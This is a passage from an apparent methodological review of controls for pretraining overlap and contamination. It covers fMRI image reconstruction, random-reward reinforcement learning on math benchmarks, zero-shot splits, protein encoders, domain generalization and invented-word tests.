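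The regression was tested on new kinds of pictures by removing one cluster at a time, such as skiing, from its training data and checking whether the features decoded from the skiing scans were closest to the skiing cluster. Accuracy was often 0%, against 2.5% for guessing among 40 clusters. It was far higher when the training set was equally small but could include skiing. CLIP and the generator had the same pretraining in both conditions, so anything they had learned about skiing was not enough to make up for the lack of skiing examples in the regression's training data.

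In another test, they compared the decoded features with the true features of the right photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. With CLIP features, the right photograph almost never ranked first. The test is hard because many training photographs are similar to the test photographs. But features from VGG19, an older image network, did moderately well on the same scans, so the scans contain some information about individual photographs.

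The usual accuracy measure can hide this failure. It asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the right photograph than to another test photograph. Suppose there are k equally common categories, and that the system tells photographs from different categories apart with probability q but only guesses within a category. Its expected accuracy is then

accuracy = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k) × q

With two categories and q = 1, this gives 75%. With 40 categories, an accuracy of 74.3% requires a q of only about 0.75. Takagi and Nishimoto's score therefore suggests that their system uses the scan, but the system could be recovering only the photograph's category.

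### Perfect features in place of the scan

Shirakawa and colleagues tested a perfect signal instead of a null one. They gave the generator the true features of each photograph in place of those predicted from the scan, as if the regression had made no errors. Both systems still produced pictures that matched the originals in meaning but not in appearance. In Brain-Diffuser, the layout features recovered the photographs well, but the CLIP features led to large departures from them. The generator would therefore still supply many visual details even if brain decoding were perfect.

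An older method, iCNN, passed this test. It adjusts an image until its VGG19 features match the features decoded from the scan. Shirakawa and colleagues also compared the methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images include simple geometric shapes and photographs from categories absent from the training set. iCNN's reconstructions remained faithful, but the two newer systems produced realistic pictures that had little to do with the originals, even when the person had looked at a plain shape. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 scans per person, which may have hurt the newer systems, though iCNN worked on the same data.

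Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that these reconstructions are largely a mixture of classification and hallucination: the regression selects a familiar category and the generator fills in the rest. The tests support this well for the CLIP features. The scan still contributes, since the classification depends on it.

### Overlap with the generator's training data

Before this critique appeared, Takagi and Nishimoto had checked their system for item overlap. They found that about 7% of their test photographs were in LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. After they removed those photographs, accuracy was 74.3%. They also switched to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which uses a different version of CLIP, and accuracy was 74.5%. They conclude that the overlap did not affect the findings of their first paper.

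This is convincing for item overlap. By the formula for CLIP's duplicates, an advantage of 20 points on the overlapping photographs would have raised the overall score by 1.4 points. The score was unchanged to one decimal place, so the advantage was probably no more than about 1.5 points. However, the remaining 93% of the photographs also show giraffes and tennis players, and the generator was certainly trained on other pictures of these. Changing the generator does not remove this structure overlap, because the new CLIP version was trained on LAION-5B too. The analysis therefore does not answer the main objection, because a generator can fill in a typical giraffe without having been trained on the test photograph.

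### Measuring how much the scan matters

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, turn the control into a number. Their review covers pictures that people imagine in the scanner, but the measure also works for pictures that they see. They run the finished system on the scan from a different trial, keep the generator's random seeds the same, and compute

neural dependence = score with the right scan − score with the wrong scan

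normalised dependence = neural dependence / (score with the right scan − chance)

A scan from another trial is a better null signal than shuffled voxels in one respect, because it is still a realistic scan. The researcher can also choose how similar the other trial's picture is to the right one. Suppose a system scores 80% with the right scans, 74% with scans for other pictures from the same category, and 50%, which is chance, with scans for random other pictures. Swapping in scans for random pictures lowers the score by 30 points, but swapping within a category lowers it by only 6, so four fifths of the score above chance would require only the category.

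Some human ratings collected by other researchers include a similar control, described in a review by Zhang and colleagues. Raters compared a picture with two reconstructions by the same system, one of them from a different brain pattern. Both reconstructions were equally realistic, so raters could not choose by realism. For pictures that people had seen in the scanner, raters chose correctly 80.1% of the time for Brain-Diffuser but only 49.6% for Takagi and Nishimoto's original system (chance is 50%). The test used only twelve such pictures, six of them simple shapes, so it can't replace the larger test on NSD. But it suggests that two systems with nearly the same design can differ greatly in how much they use the scan. For Brain-Diffuser, the result still doesn't show whether raters could recognize the individual picture or only its category.

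Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated their measure on independent data. They recommend that researchers fix the number of generated images and the selection rule in advance, which would prevent the best-of-five problem. Of the ten studies in the review, one reported a null-signal control that readers could fully check, five reported one in part, and four reported none. None of the ten reported a test with perfect features.

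### Rewards decided by a coin toss

The same control produced a surprising result in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. A popular version, called GRPO, has the model write several solutions to each problem. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes a solution more or less probable according to its advantage:

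advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four solutions get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. In the null-signal control, a coin toss decides each reward. Correct and incorrect solutions are then equally likely to get a positive advantage, so we would expect the model to learn nothing useful.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. In two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, accuracy rose little or fell, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research.

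Unlike work with a frozen encoder, reinforcement learning changes the model's own weights, so there are no fixed features to subtract. Here the starting model corresponds to the encoder, the training procedure to the method, and the reward to the signal. Random rewards still change the weights, so the 21.4 points are what the training procedure adds to the starting model's baseline score when the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct.

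A gain that remains when noise replaces the signal must come from the starting model, the problems or the procedure. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The model may have memorized the test answers in pretraining, training may have made it use an existing useful skill more often, or it may only have learned to write its answers in the expected format.

### Finishing truncated problems

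In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used partial-prompt completion to test whether models had memorized problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text, let it continue by always choosing the most probable next token, and counted how often it reproduced the remaining 40% exactly. A model that was not trained on the problem may occasionally produce a stock ending, but it should rarely reproduce the original wording and numbers.

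| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. Qwen's sharp drop is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in its pretraining data, because a general skill at guessing how mathematics problems end should have worked on the newer problems too.

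The test needs a clean benchmark for comparison, because the rate of lucky guesses depends on how much text the model gets. When given 80% of a problem, even Llama completes 17.8% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME 2025 exactly. Magar and Schwartz also found with BERT that a model can memorize test items without using them to raise its score. So partial-prompt completion shows that a model was exposed to the problems, but not that the exposure caused the 21.4 points.

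### Arithmetic made after the model

Wu and colleagues tested the cause with problems that Qwen could not have memorized. Their program, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of five or ten steps and tested it on 300 others of the same length.

The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be 1. For the correct-reward runs, they therefore gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer, b the right one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, then

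reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

An answer of 100.5 when the right answer is 100 earns about 0.75. With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

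Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that these results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation for the MATH-500 gains and directly imply contamination. Besides being new, RandomCalculation tests long decimal arithmetic, which requires different skills from the competition problems in MATH-500. The correct rewards in the new test also gave partial credit, while the random ones were still 0 or 1. Comparing old and new problems of the same kind would be more informative. The AIME competition comes close to allowing this, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanish on AIME 2025. However, that test has only 30 problems, and they are hard.

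### What random rewards strengthen

Rewards set by coin toss can't single out correct solutions, but the training procedure may still treat common and rare outputs differently. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one update can usefully change each token's probability, often to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02, while a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even with uninformative rewards.

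One such habit of Qwen's is writing code while solving a problem, although nothing runs the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% after training with spurious rewards, and that accuracy rose along with it. This suggests that training brought out an existing skill. Wu and colleagues accept the clipping mechanism but think it strengthens memorized answers instead. After training with random rewards, Qwen's solutions to MATH-500 stayed much closer to its original ones than its solutions to the arithmetic problems did. Memorization would explain this, but so would greater familiarity with the type of problem in MATH-500.

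Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They derive an upper limit on the clipping effect and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything by itself. They also report similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ, which contamination alone can't easily explain. They argue that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded at random. They too tested mostly on MATH-500, and their Llama results conflict with those of Shao and Wu. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

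### Looking for memorized answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen trained on rewards for incorrect answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full texts. In Llama, perplexity rose on both. Qwen's pattern fits a model that is getting worse at language in general but better at recalling particular answers.

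They then traced the change to layers 18 to 20. When they reset part of these layers to their original weights, accuracy on a set of supposedly memorized MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78%, so the reset removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. The same reset had no effect on LiveMathBench.

The main weakness is how Yan and colleagues chose the memorized questions. They counted a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions it got right because it had learned the format. The original model also scored 78% on questions it had supposedly got wrong, which is odd. And they treat MinervaMath as contaminated because its scores rose sharply, although in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen was given 60% of the text of each of its 272 problems and completed only one exactly.

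A later test in the same paper gives a lower estimate. Yan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise suspicious questions and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only when the probe flagged one. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer. The model then failed 19 of the 128, so about 15% of the new successes clearly depended on these neurons. The probe flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The true share of memorized answers may be higher, because other parts of the network can also store them, but the test does not show that memory explains most of the gain.

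### Random rewards as a measuring tool

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses random rewards to measure what a model is ready to learn. It proves that coin-toss rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the starting model and the text of the problems. The paper calls the performance a model can attain under such fixed training conditions its reachability.

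They applied this to saved versions of OLMo-2, whose developers released copies from many points in pretraining. The test consisted of newly generated word problems in arithmetic, so the model could not have memorized the answers. These are the average gains, in points:

| Stage of training | Starting accuracy | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | – | +0.4 | +0.5 |
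| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | – | +26.8 |

Mid-training is a later phase of training that uses more carefully chosen, task-focused data. At its start, four of eight runs with random rewards reached between 59% and 77.5%. This ability was not stable, since the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve versions from mid-training and exceeded +10 points in only three.

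In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens. Some runs kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line. The best of these runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on the real test problems. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23%. Reporting the best of 32 runs exaggerates the typical effect, but both conditions had 32 runs, so selection can't explain the difference between them.

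The model can't have been recalling answers to training problems, because its training included none. The new test problems also rule out item overlap, but not structure overlap, since the mid-training data may have contained many similar word problems. In another experiment, two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from the start of mid-training, were trained on exactly the same solutions and random rewards. When the solutions came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this gap by itself, because the same wrong solutions were rewarded in both cases. Something the model learned between those two points made it more responsive to this training.

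### Memory, skill or format

The format explanation has the simplest evidence, because changing the prompt requires no training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation, greatly lowers the scores of the base model, which had not been trained on conversations. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model already had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind the original experiment, reports that a "spurious" prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least beat the training-free baseline of a few worked examples in the prompt.

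Format also explains the small gains on LiveMathBench, where Yan and colleagues found that the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. But memory could still play a part, because a model may need the right format before it can recall a stored answer. Wu and colleagues think this happened on MATH-500. The 19.4% improvement was measured on problems that Qwen had probably memorized, so we can't use it to separate the effects of format and memory. Testing the same prompt on new problems of similar difficulty would help.

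The evidence suggests that format accounts for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 and memorized answers for some of it. Memorized test answers can't explain OLMo-2's gains on new problems, which must come from a skill the model already had, from format, or from both. How much each contributes is still uncertain.

The comparison with random rewards also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random ones. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, the difference was 75 points. A researcher who ran the control only on MATH-500 could conclude that correct rewards hardly matter, when they may matter a great deal on problems the model has not already learned to solve.

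## Selecting test cases outside the encoder's training data

The controls so far change part of the system. A researcher can instead leave the system unchanged and replace every test case that appeared in the encoder's pretraining data with one that did not. This requires no new photographs or retraining, but it does require a reliable list of what the pretraining data contained.

In the animal experiment, the researcher would move zebras, otters and any other species found in the pretraining data from the test set to the classifier's training set, and test on species absent from the pretraining data. There may be few such species if the encoder was trained on web images. The approach works best when the pretraining data had a fixed list of classes, as ImageNet does.

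### Animals that were not new

Zero-shot classification is older than CLIP. In the earlier version, researchers described each class by a list of attributes, such as stripes or hooves. A method learned from photographs of the training classes how an encoder's features relate to these attributes. It then had to name photographs of new classes from their attribute lists alone. Many methods score the match between a photograph x and a class y as

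F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

where θ(x) is the photograph's feature vector, φ(y) is the class's attribute list, and W is a matrix that the method learns. Photographs of the test classes play no part in fitting W, but they can still affect θ if the encoder trained on them.

Xian and colleagues found that this had happened in standard tests. Their frozen encoder, ResNet-101, had trained on 1,000 labelled ImageNet classes. These included six of the ten test animals in AWA1, a collection of animal photographs, among them the giant panda, the leopard and the hippopotamus. For each dataset, they drew a new split with the same number of test classes, none of them among the 1,000. Averaging their published accuracies over 13 methods gives these results, in percent:

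| Dataset | Old test classes in ImageNet training | Old split | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 (animals) | 6 of 10 | 69.8 | 53.3 |
| aPY (animals and objects) | 7 of 12 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 45.3 | 44.5 |

On AWA1, every method lost at least 8 points, but some lost far more than others. Six of the 13 show the range:

| Method | AWA1, old | AWA1, new | CUB, old | CUB, new |
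|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZSL | 80.5 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| SJE | 76.7 | 65.6 | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| ALE | 78.6 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| SYNC | 72.2 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 55.6 |
| SAE | 80.6 | 53.0 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| DAP | 57.1 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 40.0 |

The ranking changed on the new splits. SAE fell from first place on AWA1 to ninth, so a researcher who used the old AWA1 results to choose a method for animals absent from the encoder's training data would have chosen badly. Across all the datasets, GFZSL stayed first, but SYNC dropped from second to seventh. In the original comparison of ten methods, which did not include GFZSL, Xian and colleagues ranked SYNC first on the old splits and ALE first on the new ones.

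### Some unseen classes are harder than others

The 16-point drop on AWA1 is not a clean measure of exposure, because the new test classes may also be harder. Telling a dolphin from a seal may be harder than telling a pig from a leopard, whatever the encoder trained on. A gap between exposed and unexposed cases therefore has two parts:

score on exposed cases − score on unexposed cases = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty

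The aPY results suggest that the second part can be large. More than half of aPY's old test classes were exposed, about the same share as in AWA1, yet nine of the 13 methods scored higher on the new split, even with fewer than half as many training images (5,932 instead of 12,695). Either exposure did not help on aPY, or the new test classes were easier by enough to offset the benefit.

Xian and colleagues also tested SYNC on ImageNet classes outside the 1,000 on which the encoder had trained. It reached 15.8% on the 500 classes with the most photographs and 5.8% on the 500 with the fewest. The encoder had trained on neither group, so the ten-point gap shows a difference in difficulty that exposure to the classes can't explain.

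Xian and colleagues collected AWA2, a set of 37,322 other photographs of the same 50 animals. Repeating the AWA1 test on these photographs gave an average drop of 16.4 points, almost the same as before, which rules out a quirk of the original photographs as the cause. But the classes were the same, so the drop could still come from differences in how hard they are.

### Proteins without relatives in the database

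With proteins, a researcher needs a measure of similarity instead of a list of classes. Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, studied the prediction of melting points, the temperatures at which proteins lose their folded shape. They compared two ways of dividing the data:

- The naive split sorts the downstream proteins into clusters of similar sequences and keeps each cluster on one side. No test protein then closely resembles a training protein, but it may well resemble one in the encoder's pretraining database.
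- The pretraining-aware split also keeps the test proteins apart from the pretraining database.

Hermann and colleagues report that leakage distorted measured performance by an average of 11.1% compared with the pretraining-aware split. Their wording best fits a relative change, but *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) cites the figure as an absolute one. If the score on the pretraining-aware split were 0.60, the score on the naive split would be about 0.67 for a relative change and 0.71 for an absolute one. The two splits also test different proteins, so the figure may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

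Thorstenson's own experiment shows how few test cases such a filter can leave. The task was to predict which amino acids, far apart in a protein's chain, lie close together once it folds. Thorstenson built the test set for the encoder ESM-2 in four steps:

1. Start with 553 proteins whose structures became public in or after September 2022, later than the 2021 database on which ESM-2 trained.
2. Search UniRef50, a database with one representative for each cluster of similar proteins. Discard every test protein that matches a representative with at least 50% identical amino acids over at least 80% of its length. This leaves 56.
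3. Discard the shortest proteins, which leaves 39.
4. Use ten to set up the method and 29 to test it.

Choosing proteins by date would not have been enough, since nine out of ten of the recent ones had a close match in the database. The filter is stricter than necessary, however, because Thorstenson searched a current version of UniRef50, which contains proteins that ESM-2 never trained on. The 0.5% of clusters held out of ESM-2's pretraining would have supplied unseen proteins, but the original split was not available when NVIDIA repeated the pretraining, and its engineers had to make a new one.

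Thorstenson compared two methods of reading contacts out of a frozen encoder. The older method, the Categorical Jacobian, changes each amino acid in turn and records how the encoder's predictions for the others change. The new method averages a few of the encoder's attention maps, which are tables of how strongly each position draws on every other. Both methods scored 30 to 36 points lower on the filtered proteins than on an ordinary benchmark of 200 proteins.

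Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper bound on the contribution of pretraining overlap, and acknowledges that the filtered proteins may be harder. The definition of a contact also differed between the two datasets, which use distances between different atoms. The drop is an upper bound only if these other changes made the test harder.

The filtered test is still informative about which method is better, even though nobody can say how much of the 30-point drop came from exposure. On the 29 filtered proteins, the new method beat the old one by 9 points with ESM-2. Both methods used the same proteins and the same encoder, so a harder test can't by itself favour one of them.

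Stricter splits often make the test harder as a side effect. DataSAIL is a tool that divides biological data so that training and test items are as dissimilar as possible. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* reports that, for small molecules, the splits with the least leakage also had the largest drops in score compared with random splits.

### Photographs as an unseen style

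Domain generalization raises a different problem, because the classes are the same in training and testing and only the style or setting is meant to be new. A method might be trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches, then tested on photographs. If its encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, most of the images it has already seen are photographs, so the test style is not new to it.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looked for signs of this by comparing a linear probe on a frozen encoder with fine-tuning of the whole network. The probe relies more on pretraining than fine-tuning does, and less on the training styles. On the PACS dataset, the probe matched fine-tuning when the test style was photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but was far behind on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). On OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in four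 styles, the probe was ahead on average (67.9% against 65.5%). In general, the probe did better relative to fine-tuning the more closely the test style resembled ImageNet.

Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that ImageNet training leaks information about the test. It is good evidence that the score depends heavily on pretraining when the styles are similar. But as Yu and colleagues mention, a probe can also outperform fine-tuning because fine-tuning damages features that were already good. That could happen without any overlap in classes.

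When they switched to self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, the probe lost its advantage. With MoCo-v2, it scored 43.4% on OfficeHome, against 57.3% for fine-tuning. They conclude that self-supervised pretraining leaks less. Such pretraining does avoid labels, but the probe's low scores are weak evidence that it leaks less. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised encoder, the probe reached only 7.5% while fine-tuning reached 53.8%, so those features were probably just hard for a linear probe to use. Self-supervised training on ImageNet also leaves the encoder familiar with photographs.

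Their recommended protocol is to start from self-supervised or random weights and to test each trained model on several styles at once. Testing on several styles addresses another leak, which occurs when researchers choose a method's settings by looking at its test score. In one group of photographs from NICO++, which shows objects against different backgrounds, choosing settings this way raised accuracy by 0.49 points with one test background but by only 0.10 with three, because the same settings had to suit all three.

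Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods under the old and new protocols. The table gives the average gain of five of them over plain fine-tuning on the same encoder, in points, with their rank among the ten:

| Method | Gain, supervised weights | Rank | Gain, MoCo-v2 weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +3.3 | 1 | +3.3 | 1 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | 2 | +2.1 | 3 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | 3 | −0.3 | 8 |
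| SagNet | +0.6 | 4 | −0.5 | 9 |
| RSC | −0.6 | 7 | +2.2 | 2 |

SWAD's gain is the same with both encoders, so labelled pretraining is unlikely to explain it. RSC would have seemed useless under the old protocol. Fishr and SagNet drop sharply in rank but lose only about one point each. On a third encoder, a self-supervised vision transformer, the methods in second to sixth place were within 0.2 points of each other, so their order means little.

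Training from random weights removes the effect of pretraining, but only two of the datasets were large enough for it. The resulting ranking correlated better with the MoCo-v2 ranking (0.58) than with the supervised one (0.26), as Yu and colleagues would expect, but with only ten methods, both correlations are very uncertain. The new protocol also tried fewer settings per method and, on the two largest datasets, used different combinations of training and test styles, so labelled pretraining may not explain every change in rank.

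### Sorting images by how well the encoder matches them

Removing every style or class that CLIP saw in pretraining would leave almost nothing to test. Teterwak and colleagues instead divided the test images by how well CLIP had learned them, using an alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between the features of an image and those of a phrase that names its class. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. Of the remaining images, they called those above 0.21 "in-pretraining" and the rest "out-of-pretraining".

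The averages over five datasets, in percent, were:

| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO and MPA combined | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Trained on the test style too | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining already provided and don't learn new general features. They also note that CLIPood's small lead over the combination of two older methods disappears on the poorly matched images.

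The names of the two groups are misleading, because a poor match does not mean that the pretraining data lacked such images. Teterwak and colleagues also measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images, and found that this predicted accuracy much less well. In most of the datasets, images with small objects tended to have lower alignment scores. A photograph of a street with one car in the corner matches "a photo of a car" poorly even if the encoder trained on millions of cars.

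The reference model in the last row of the table trained on most images of every style, including the test style, so it did not have to generalize to a new one. Its drop therefore helps to estimate how much harder the poorly matched images are. It lost 15.2 points on them, compared with 27.6 for CLIPood. By this standard, more than half of CLIPood's drop would have occurred without a new style. If the wildlife-camera dataset, on which every method did badly, is excluded, the drops are 23.6 points for CLIPood and 16.4 for the reference model. On OfficeHome, CLIPood beat the reference model in both groups.

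But the reference model started from the same encoder, so gaps in pretraining may have hurt it too. Its drop measures how hard the images are for this encoder after training on their style, not how hard they are for encoders in general. The shift to a new style explains less of the gap than it appears to from the headline numbers, but we cannot tell from this split how much of the rest comes from missing pretraining data.

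### Keeping the difficulty constant

The simplest remedy is to keep the test cases and change the training data. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) does this for substructure-tuning, which gives protein encoders extra training on the parts that make up proteins. One run excluded from the extra training data every protein that also occurred in a test set, 31,191 out of 423,885. A stricter run excluded all 131,440 with more than 30% similarity to a test protein over 80% overlap. Scores stayed largely the same, and because the test proteins were identical each time, a change in difficulty can't have hidden a drop. However, the check covers only the extra training and doesn't remove any exposure the original encoder had to the test proteins.

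A researcher can also keep the test and change the encoder, as Yu and colleagues did. Xian and colleagues came across an accidental example. SYNC's published result on SUN, 62.8%, used an encoder trained on MIT Places, a scene dataset that shares classes with SUN's test set. With Xian and colleagues' ImageNet encoder, SYNC scored 59.1%. The 3.7-point difference can't come from easier test classes, but it may come from the general benefit of pretraining on scenes rather than from the shared classes. Ideally, the two encoders would differ only in whether their pretraining data overlap with the test. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* attempts this comparison by retraining protein encoders.

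Unlearning is an approximation that takes less compute. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP until its features for DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, were hard to distinguish from its features for random noise, while also training it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. As a control, they trained another copy on the captioned images alone. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 57.2% for the control and 45.5% after unlearning. But average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 49.7% to 45.5%, so the procedure removed more than intended.

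They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on ImageNet with several methods. On ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons and origami, their own method, CLIP-DCA, scored 9.6 points higher than plain fine-tuning. The gap shrank to 4.7 points when the same extra captioned images were added to plain fine-tuning.

When the test has to contain different exposed and unexposed cases, a second encoder can serve as a yardstick. Let encoder A have trained on the exposed classes and encoder B on neither group. Then, with the same method on both,

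effect of exposure ≈ (A's exposed score − A's unexposed score) − (B's exposed score − B's unexposed score)

Suppose the animal classifier scores 90% on exposed species and 75% on unexposed ones with encoder A, and 60% and 52% with encoder B, which was exposed to neither group. A's gap is 15 points and B's is 8, so an estimated 7 points of A's gap come from exposure. This estimate assumes that a difference in difficulty lowers both encoders' scores by the same number of points. That is doubtful when either encoder scores close to 100% or to chance, so an untrained network, though the easiest B to obtain, is often a poor choice. An encoder like B could also have served as a baseline for CLIP's Overlap and Clean subsets, which likewise contained different images.

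A researcher without a second encoder can still put limits on the score. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined language models that could reproduce complete test questions and answers. They kept these questions in the test but gave the models no credit for them, which substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking.

Suppose that 30 of 100 questions leaked, and that a model answers 27 of those and 42 of the other 70 correctly. Its ordinary score is 69%. Deleting the leaked questions gives 60%, and counting them as wrong gives 42%. If exposure never hurt and helped only on the leaked questions, the score without exposure lies between 42% and 69%, however hard those questions are. Ranking models by the lower limit can place a strong model below a weaker one with less exposure, because the limit depends partly on how many questions leaked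 to each model. The range also widens with exposure, and would span as much as 60 points in the old AWA1 test, where six of the ten animals were exposed.

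## Making test material the encoder cannot have met

When an encoder has trained on much of the web, a researcher may find no test cases it hasn't seen and have to make them, as Wu and colleagues did with their arithmetic problems. A researcher can also add invented elements to an existing test, or wait for data produced after the encoder was trained.

### Words held out of training

Psychologists have long used invented words. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a made-up creature called a wug, then showed them two and asked for the plural. A child who answered "wugs" must have been applying a rule, because nobody had taught them that plural. If the creature had been a slug, the child might only have remembered hearing "slugs".

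Tests of compositional generalization similarly check whether a language model can understand new combinations of words it already knows. *COGS* (2020) introduced a benchmark in which a model has to turn an English sentence into a formula that states who did what to whom. "Hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as the subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat", and the test uses it as the object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". Of the benchmark's 21 kinds of generalization, 18 put a known word into a new role like this, and the other three require new sentence structures. SCAN, an older benchmark of commands such as "turn left after jump twice", also withholds certain words from the complex commands used in training.

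This control works only for a model trained only on the benchmark. T5, a language model often used in these tests, was pretrained on a trillion tokens of English web text. That text almost certainly includes many sentences with a hedgehog as the object, even though the benchmark's training set has none.

*Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining improves scores on both benchmarks. Exposure to the withheld combinations probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because models pretrained only on other languages, or only on programming code, also generalized better than models trained from scratch. This evidence isn't conclusive, since code and foreign web pages contain some English, but they should contain few of the withheld combinations.

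### Replacing the hedgehog

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) measured the problem in *Uncontrolled lexical exposure leads to overestimation of compositional generalization in pretrained models*. They replaced each controlled word in COGS, in both the sentence and the formula, and fine-tuned T5 on the modified training set. They tried two kinds of replacement:

- An invented string, such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw". They searched T5's pretraining data to confirm that the strings did not occur there. T5 reads such a string as a series of familiar fragments.
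- A new symbol with its own new feature vector. T5 cannot have trained on it, because the symbol was not in its vocabulary.

T5 answered 83% of the test correctly with the original words, 64% to 69% with invented strings, and at most 32% with new vectors. Kim and colleagues describe the differences of 14 to 19 points and about 51 points as overestimation due to uncontrolled exposure.

The obvious objection is that invented words may be harder for reasons unrelated to what T5 has read. T5 has to copy "bahufowu" into the formula without a mistake, for example, and it has had much more practice at writing "hedgehog". Kim and colleagues anticipated this with another test, in which the controlled word keeps the role it had in training. If "bahufowu" was a subject in training, it is a subject again, in a new sentence. Errors here show trouble with the word itself, since no new combination is involved.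 These are the accuracies in percent, leaving out the test items with new sentence structures:

| Controlled words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Long random strings | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| Short random strings | 75.0 | 79.8 |
| Long strings of alternating consonants and vowels | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| Short strings of alternating consonants and vowels | 69.9 | 74.0 |
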